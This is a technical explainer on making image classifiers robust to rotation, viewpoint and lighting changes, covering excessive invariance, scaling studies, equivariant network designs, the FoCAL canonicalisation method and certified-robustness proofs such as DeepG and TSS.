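
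As long as L is below 90, the ranges don't overlap, and a network can learn both digits. The 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues used is well within this limit. When L is more than 90, some pictures could be either digit. Their share is

2 − 180/L

At L = 100, 20% of the pictures are ambiguous. A network can do no better than chance on these, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Its worst-case accuracy cannot exceed 50%, because a digit turned 90 degrees could be a 6 or a 9. If the network labels it a 6, it misclassifies every 9 at some angle, and if it labels it a 9, it misclassifies every 6 at some angle. At L = 180, every picture is ambiguous, and even average accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

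Training on the worst transformation would make the conflict worse. For each 6, it would pick the angle at which the network is most likely to answer 9, and train the network to answer 6. If training rotated only the 6s through a full circle, it would reduce accuracy on upright 9s, just as cropping cars reduced accuracy on wheels.

A network that calls a 6 a 6 at every angle is perfectly consistent under rotation, but it is wrong when the rotation has turned the 6 into a 9. This is excessive invariance, where the model's answer stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. The robot-control model that learned to ignore colour under changing light had the same fault.

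In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured excessive invariance to pixel-level changes in MNIST digits. They altered digits until people read them differently, for example by changing about 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. Their program found the most similar picture of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and copied parts of it into the original. They also altered some digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

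One network was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits, even if every pixel value changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered by the program within that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, agreement was 12%. The proof was correct, but changes that large can turn one digit into another, so the original label may no longer be right.

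An undefended network did better than all the robust ones on the digits that had been altered so that people read them differently. Adding small rotations and shifts to the pixel-level training reduced the excessive invariance, but not to the undefended network's level. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing a distance measure that always separates harmless changes from meaningful ones is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. For rotation, a designer can at least choose a different limit for each task, such as 30 degrees for digits, perhaps a full circle for satellite photographs, and no rotation for arrows.

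### Can scale replace special training?

Larger models and more varied data have produced some of the same gains as viewpoint training. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues tested 40 models trained on ImageNet, and the best scored 29.4% on ImageNet-V+. MetaCLIP, which learned from 2.5 billion captioned pictures, later scored 66.4% without viewpoint training. It averaged 62.7% over four viewpoint tests, slightly more than the 62.3% scored by an OpenCLIP model of the same design after Omniview-Tuning. OpenCLIP had learned from about two billion pictures, so the choice of pictures probably mattered more than their number.

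MetaCLIP scored 88.3% on ordinary photographs of the same 100 categories, 22 points more than on ImageNet-V+. The true gap may be larger, because the difficult views in ImageNet-V+ came from a search for views that fooled earlier models. A new search against MetaCLIP would probably find harder ones.

The broadest recent comparison of scale also suggests that more data helps only slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The changes included altered colours and contrast, geometric patterns laid over the picture, noise, and artistic styles. They measured how often a change turned a correct answer wrong, and fitted

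failure rate (%) = 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Ten times more data lowered the failure rate by about 3 percentage points. On this trend, cutting the rate from 30% to 10% would take about two million times more data. Ten times more parameters lowered the rate by about 13 points. Since large models usually train on large collections, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together. The effect of data then shrank to half a point, while the effect of size stayed near 13.

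The choice of training pictures mattered here too. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully chosen pictures, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures came close but did not beat it. Special training could still make up for a model's small size, as when a ResNet-50 trained on the geometric patterns came close to human accuracy on them, although the benefit did not carry over to patterns in new colours.

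None of these tests included rotations, shifts or new viewpoints. Wani and colleagues' results for rotations and shifts are less encouraging, since larger vision-language models were no less sensitive to them than smaller ones.

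## Can network design or a step before recognition supply the invariance?

Training makes a model more likely to give an image and its rotated copy the same answer, but doesn't guarantee it. Network design can guarantee invariance in a few cases. For example, some shift-invariant networks give the same answer when an image is shifted circularly. For rotation, the guarantee is exact for quarter turns but only approximate for the smaller tilts of a hand-held camera.

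### Averaging over quarter turns

Let f be any classifier that returns a score for each category, and let r stand for a quarter turn. Define a new classifier F that averages f over the four quarter turns:

F(x) = [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)] / 4

Given the turned picture rx, the new classifier computes

F(rx) = [f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) + f(x)] / 4

because four quarter turns restore the original. The sum has the same four terms in a different order, so F(rx) = F(x). This holds even if f is an untrained network, which shows how little the guarantee says about accuracy. If f recognises only upright pictures, three of the four terms are close to useless.

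The argument fails for a tilt of 30 degrees. For an upright picture, F averages the scores at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For the tilted picture, it averages the scores at 30, 120, 210 and 300 degrees, so the two averages share no terms.

Averaging over twelve turns of 30 degrees would make the angles match again, but not the pixels. Each turn averages neighbouring pixels, so two software turns of 30 degrees give a blurrier picture than one turn of 60, and the terms of the two sums agree only roughly. A different grid doesn't solve this, because a square grid lines up with itself only after multiples of 90 degrees, a hexagonal grid only after multiples of 60, and no regular grid does so after 30.

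### Building the symmetry into every layer

Averaging runs the whole network four times and combines only the final scores. Taco Cohen and Max Welling's *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) instead built symmetry under quarter turns and mirror images into the network's layers. In the rotation version, the network applies each filter in four orientations and keeps the four sets of responses separate. Turning the picture a quarter turn rotates each set of responses and moves it to the next orientation's place. The network is therefore equivariant, with a map M that only reorders numbers. Later layers share their weights in a pattern that preserves this reordering, so they can learn how the parts of a face are arranged whichever of the four ways the face points. Averaging over positions and orientations at the end makes the label invariant.

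Adapting transformers took longer because their patches and position codes also break this symmetry. In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt each component of the transformer. They describe each patch with filters in several orientations. Patches that trade places under a quarter turn, such as those in the four corners, share one position code. They prove that the network is exactly equivariant, but only to quarter turns and reflections.

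The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet. The rotation and reflection versions are separate networks.

| Model, symmetry built in | Standard (%) | Equivariant (%) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tiny, rotation | 74.3 | 74.4 | 6 → 8 |
| Vision transformer, small, reflection | 78.2 | 78.7 | 22 → 17 |
| Vision transformer, base, reflection | 77.2 | 80.3 | 87 → 38 |
| Swin, tiny, rotation | 81.0 | 82.1 | 28 → 28 |
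| Swin, tiny, reflection | 81.0 | 81.1 | 28 → 31 |

The largest gain came from reflection, so it isn't evidence that building in rotation helps. The baseline was also weak. The standard base model did worse than the small one, while DeiT, a transformer of the same size with a better training recipe, reached 81.8%. Sharing weights probably helped here by leaving fewer parameters to overfit. With Swin, the equivariant version raised the score for locating objects on COCO from 43.7 to 45.4 and the score for outlining regions on ADE20K from 44.5 to 44.9. These scores, all from ordinary test pictures, show that the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy and sometimes improves it. They don't measure tolerance of quarter turns, which the proof establishes.

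The constraint seems to help mainly when training data is scarce. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, tested this on PatternNet, a set of 30,400 aerial images in 38 categories. Aerial images suit the method because they have no natural upright position. With a tenth of the training data, about 64 images per category, the ordinary transformer did clearly worse than the equivariant ones. With all the data, the models performed almost identically. On a hexagonal grid with little data, a network built for turns of 120 degrees slightly outperformed one built for turns of 60 degrees, so more symmetry was not always better. These networks had at most half a million parameters, so the results may not hold for large ones.

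### Built in or learned?

Researchers disagree about whether to build symmetry into a network or let the network learn it from transformed copies of the training data. Building symmetry in guarantees it and reduces the data needed, but it also complicates the software and can be too strict. A network that must ignore half turns, for example, can't tell a 6 from a 9. Some prominent systems have moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, had rotational symmetry built in, but its successor, AlphaFold 3, learns it from transformed copies of its training data.

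Theory partly supports learning the invariance from transformed images. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) compares an equivariant network with an ordinary one that has the same layers but unrestricted weights. If the ordinary network starts with equivariant weights and trains on every transformed copy equally, its weights follow the same path as those of the equivariant network, so augmentation and design are equivalent in this idealised case.

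The equivalence can be unstable, though, like a ball rolling along a ridge. Real training uses random copies, and a small push may send the weights away from the equivariant path for good. Nordenfors and Flinth therefore add a penalty,

(γ/2) × (size of the non-equivariant part of the weights)²

and prove that a large enough γ pulls the weights back. They tried this on MNIST with quarter turns, starting slightly off the path. At γ = 1, the network with augmentation stayed close to equivariance, while the one without it drifted considerably. At γ = 0.0001, the augmented network drifted too. The experiment measured distance in the weights, not accuracy, and a designer who can compute the penalty already knows which weights are equivariant and could simply impose them.

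*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) shows that averaging over networks can make predictions exactly equivariant. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution over weights and predicts by averaging over many draws from it. If the starting distribution is symmetric and training includes every transformed copy of each example, the distribution stays symmetric throughout training. The average prediction is then equivariant, though the individual draws need not be. In practice the average uses a limited number of draws, T, and the bound on the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many draws.

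The most recent experiments also favour learning, though they did not use photographs. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small, plain transformer on point clouds, which describe an object by the three-dimensional coordinates of points on its surface. It learned to ignore shifts and changes of scale from few transformed copies. Rotations needed more copies, and combinations of rotation and shift were harder still. The transformer also tolerated larger transformations than those in training, whereas Perin and Deny's networks often failed on poses of a digit that were left out of training.

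Point clouds give the transformer a shortcut. Attention compares points through products of their coordinates, such as

xᵢ · xⱼ

which don't change when the whole object turns. When a photograph turns, by contrast, the contents of every patch change. A point cloud also includes the back of the object and needs no interpolation. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn rotation when the input makes it easy, and leaves open whether it can do so as cheaply from pixels.

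The dispute remains unsettled for large collections of photographs. For aerial or microscope images, where every orientation is equally likely and labels are scarce, designing the network to handle quarter turns looks like the better choice. This helps little with hand-held cameras, because photographers rarely turn the camera by exactly 90 degrees except to switch between portrait and landscape. Tilts of 5 or 10 degrees are more common, and the network still has to learn to tolerate those.

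### Why viewpoint and lighting have no exact design

To handle a change of view from front to side, an equivariant design needs a formula that turns an object's front photograph into its side photograph. No such formula exists, because two objects can look the same from the front but different from the side. For example, a mug with its handle hidden behind it gives the same front photograph as a beaker of the same shape and colour that has no handle. The formula would need to give two different results for that one photograph.

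Exact invariance to viewpoint would harm recognition. Seen from the front, with its handle hidden, the mug looks the same as the beaker. If a classifier gave the same label to every view of the mug, and the same label to every view of the beaker, the two labels would have to be the same because the objects share that front view. The classifier could then not tell the mug from the beaker even when the handle was visible.

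The same argument applies to lighting, because a dark patch may be paint or a shadow, and only a shadow moves when the lamp does. Dimming or tinting the whole picture uniformly doesn't cause this problem.

The certificate that Ruan and colleagues devised for camera positions relies on a renderer built from many photographs, because one photograph doesn't determine how an object looks from another side. With only one, a program has to estimate the hidden side from what such objects usually look like.

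### Choosing the most typical version

FoCAL makes such guesses before recognition and leaves the recogniser unchanged. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, describe it as "vary and rank":

1. Generate candidate versions of the picture, such as eight copies turned in steps of 45 degrees.
2. Give each candidate an "energy", which is low if the picture looks typical.
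3. Pass the candidate with the lowest energy to the recogniser.

The energy comes from two existing models. CLIP scores how well the picture matches each category name, and its part of the energy is

α × (mean score) − β × (highest score)

which is low when one category stands out. The other part comes from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. The program adds noise to the candidate, has the model predict that noise, and measures the squared error. The model learned from ordinary pictures, so its error tends to be smaller on a picture that looks ordinary.

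As with the average over quarter turns, the guarantee holds because turning the picture only reorders the candidates. A picture and its turned copy produce the same set, so the candidate with the lowest energy is the same for both, barring ties. Any energy, even a meaningless one, would give this guarantee, but a good one matters for accuracy because the recogniser should receive a version it can handle. With 45-degree steps the guarantee is again only approximate, because the program has to interpolate pixels.

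The table gives ImageNet results for three recognisers. "Rotated" means that images were turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees. The last row shows what a program would achieve if it always knew the angle, so any drop in accuracy there comes only from turning and cropping the images.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, upright | ResNet-50, rotated | Vision transformer, upright | Vision transformer, rotated | CLIP, upright | CLIP, rotated |
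|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 | 58.8 | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| FoCAL | 64.4 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Known angle | 73.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |

FoCAL recovered most of the accuracy lost on rotated pictures but lowered accuracy on upright ones, by almost nine points for ResNet-50, because it sometimes turned an upright picture the wrong way. It raises overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the pictures arrive at a random angle for ResNet-50, or about 22% for CLIP. An ordinary photo collection would usually contain a smaller share than either. Singhal and colleagues suggest applying the method only where needed, and in a first experiment they could tell upright pictures from others 95% of the time. The ImageNet test used only the CLIP part of the energy, to save computation. In a separate comparison, CLIP alone found the right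 orientation for 68.9% of pictures and both parts together for 89.5%, so the full method might do less harm.

FoCAL did much better than averaging a recogniser's answers over randomly transformed copies of a picture, a method similar to the voting used by Engstrom and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by multiples of 45 degrees, CLIP scored 65.4% without correction, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with FoCAL. With rotations this large, most of the averaged copies are badly oriented.

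### New views, colours and daylight

To handle changes in viewpoint, FoCAL uses TRELLIS, a program that builds a three-dimensional model from one picture and generates the parts the picture doesn't show. FoCAL then ranks 60 rendered views of that model. On computer-rendered objects, accuracy on the hardest view of each object rose from 12% to 62%. This test covered only about a third of the collection, because Singhal and colleagues had first removed objects with confusing labels or very few recognisable views.

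Much of that gain does not require ranking. On the hardest views, one random view from TRELLIS, chosen without any ranking, gave 56.2%, while FoCAL gave 61.6% in the same test. The hardest view is by definition one on which the recogniser does badly, so almost any other view will help. Ranking made a bigger difference on the easiest views, where FoCAL scored 93.3% and a random view 75.3%.

The same problem affects the test on real videos from Common Objects in 3D. Singhal and colleagues chose frames for which the recogniser gave the correct label a probability below 0.3. FoCAL raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but turning the flat picture by a random angle raised it to 38.8%, which accounts for 33 of the 44 points. The test gives little evidence of how FoCAL would affect frames that the recogniser already gets right.

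Results for colour and contrast were more modest. FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9 points under colour shifts and 4.1 under contrast changes, with gains of nearly 15 and 12 points for the largest changes. It restores true colours poorly. Its median error on a standard colour-correction test was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a specialised method, because it searches for a typical picture rather than an accurate one. For example, it might remove the red light from a sunset.

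The energy favoured the daytime picture in 91% of pairs showing street scenes by day and by night. The test did not measure whether recognition improved. The daytime version of a real night photograph would also contain invented detail wherever the camera had recorded only black.

| Change | Candidates | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 8 | 0.47 |
| Contrast | 12 | 1.22 |
| Colour | 35 | 5.2 |
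| Viewpoint | 61 | 13.3 |

These times come from unoptimised code, and evaluating candidates in parallel could shorten them, but thirteen seconds is far too slow for a moving robot. In an exploratory test that used FoCAL's energy to guide a virtual camera through three-dimensional scenes, each scene took about four minutes, and the camera still sometimes ended at a bad view. Users also have to decide in advance which kind of change to correct, and combining several kinds multiplies the number of candidates.

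Mental rotation inspired Singhal and colleagues, but FoCAL resembles it only loosely. FoCAL scores the same eight candidates whatever the angle, so its delay doesn't grow with the tilt as a person's does. It also scores every candidate with CLIP, which is a form of recognition, so the program partly recognises the object in order to turn it upright. It is also doubtful that people turn familiar objects upright in order to name them.

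### Proving that no angle changes the answer

Testing 31 angles leaves the angles between them unchecked. A certificate covers those too, by proving, for one picture and one network, that no angle in a range changes the label. The DeepG method produces such proofs. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains how DeepG works and presents a faster version.

As the angle θ changes, the value of each pixel in the turned picture traces a curve. The interpolation formula determines that curve exactly:

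value at (u, v) = Σ p(k, l) × max(0, 1 − |u − k|) × max(0, 1 − |v − l|)

Here (u, v) is the point in the original picture from which the pixel takes its value, and p(k, l) is the original value at grid point (k, l). DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines:

1. Sample some angles and fit a line, Aθ + B, just below the curve at those angles.
2. Compute a limit L on how fast the gap between curve and line can change.
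3. Divide the range into short intervals. In an interval of width w, the gap can't be smaller than its value at the midpoint minus L × w/2.
4. If that lower limit is negative anywhere, split the worst interval to get a tighter limit, and finally lower the line by whatever is still missing.

Suppose an interval is 2 degrees wide, the gap at its midpoint is 0.03, and the gap can change by at most 0.02 per degree. Every angle in the interval is within 1 degree of the midpoint, so the gap is at least 0.03 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.01 throughout, and the line is safe. DeepG's result is a proof because DeepG derives its limit on steepness from the picture and the formula, whereas GeoRobust derives its limit from the angles already tried.

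DeepG repeats this for a line above each curve. A second program then follows the whole region between the lines through the network and checks whether the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other label. If it is, the network gives the correct label at every angle. A failed check is inconclusive, because the region also contains many pictures that are not rotations of the original. Cohen and colleagues replaced the slow step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate all at once, which made the method up to 526 times faster. They intend it for recognising runways from aircraft.

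### Certificates through random changes

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, gives up some certainty to handle larger networks. Like the certificate for camera positions, it certifies a "smoothed" classifier, which returns the network's most frequent label under random changes.

The method is simplest for changes that combine neatly, such as adding 10 to every pixel value and then 20, which is the same as adding 30. Rotation doesn't combine neatly, because of interpolation. For rotation, the program therefore adds random noise to the pixels and certifies the answer at many sampled angles, 556 of them for a CIFAR-10 picture. Each certificate also covers every picture within a distance R of the sampled one:

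R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. The program then computes how far a picture turned by any angle in between can lie from the nearest sample. If that distance is always less than R, the certificates cover the whole range.

The table shows certified accuracy, the share of 500 test pictures for which the smoothed classifier is right and provably keeps its answer. The proofs hold with 99.9% confidence.

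| Certified accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 99.6 (8 pixels) | 80.8 (20 pixels) | 50.0 (100 pixels) |
| Brightness | 98.2 (±50%) | 87.0 (±40%) | 70.0 (±40%) |
| Brightness and contrast | 97.6 (±50%) | 82.4 (±40%) | 61.4 (±40%) |
| Rotation | 97.4 (±50°) | 63.6 (±30°) | 30.4 (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2 (±30%) | 58.8 (±30%) | 26.4 (±30%) |

In the same comparison, the original DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees but only 10.6% for up to 30, and had no result for ImageNet. Smoothing certified 70.6% and 63.6% for the same two ranges. The brightness and contrast rows cover only changes that affect the whole picture evenly, so their guarantees don't apply when a lamp moves.

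On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier gained almost no robustness in practice, despite the proof. When Li and colleagues searched for damaging rotations, it classified 37.8% of pictures correctly, compared with 37.0% for an ordinary network. For scaling, it did worse than the ordinary network, at 36.4% compared with 49.8%. Smoothing helped a lot on CIFAR-10, where the classifier coped better with the noise. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it raised accuracy from 21.4% to 69.4%.

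These proofs cover rotations performed by software, which interpolates the pixel values. A tilted camera records the scene again on its own grid, so its values differ slightly from the interpolated ones. Li and colleagues also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which excludes the new content that would appear at the edges when a real camera turns.
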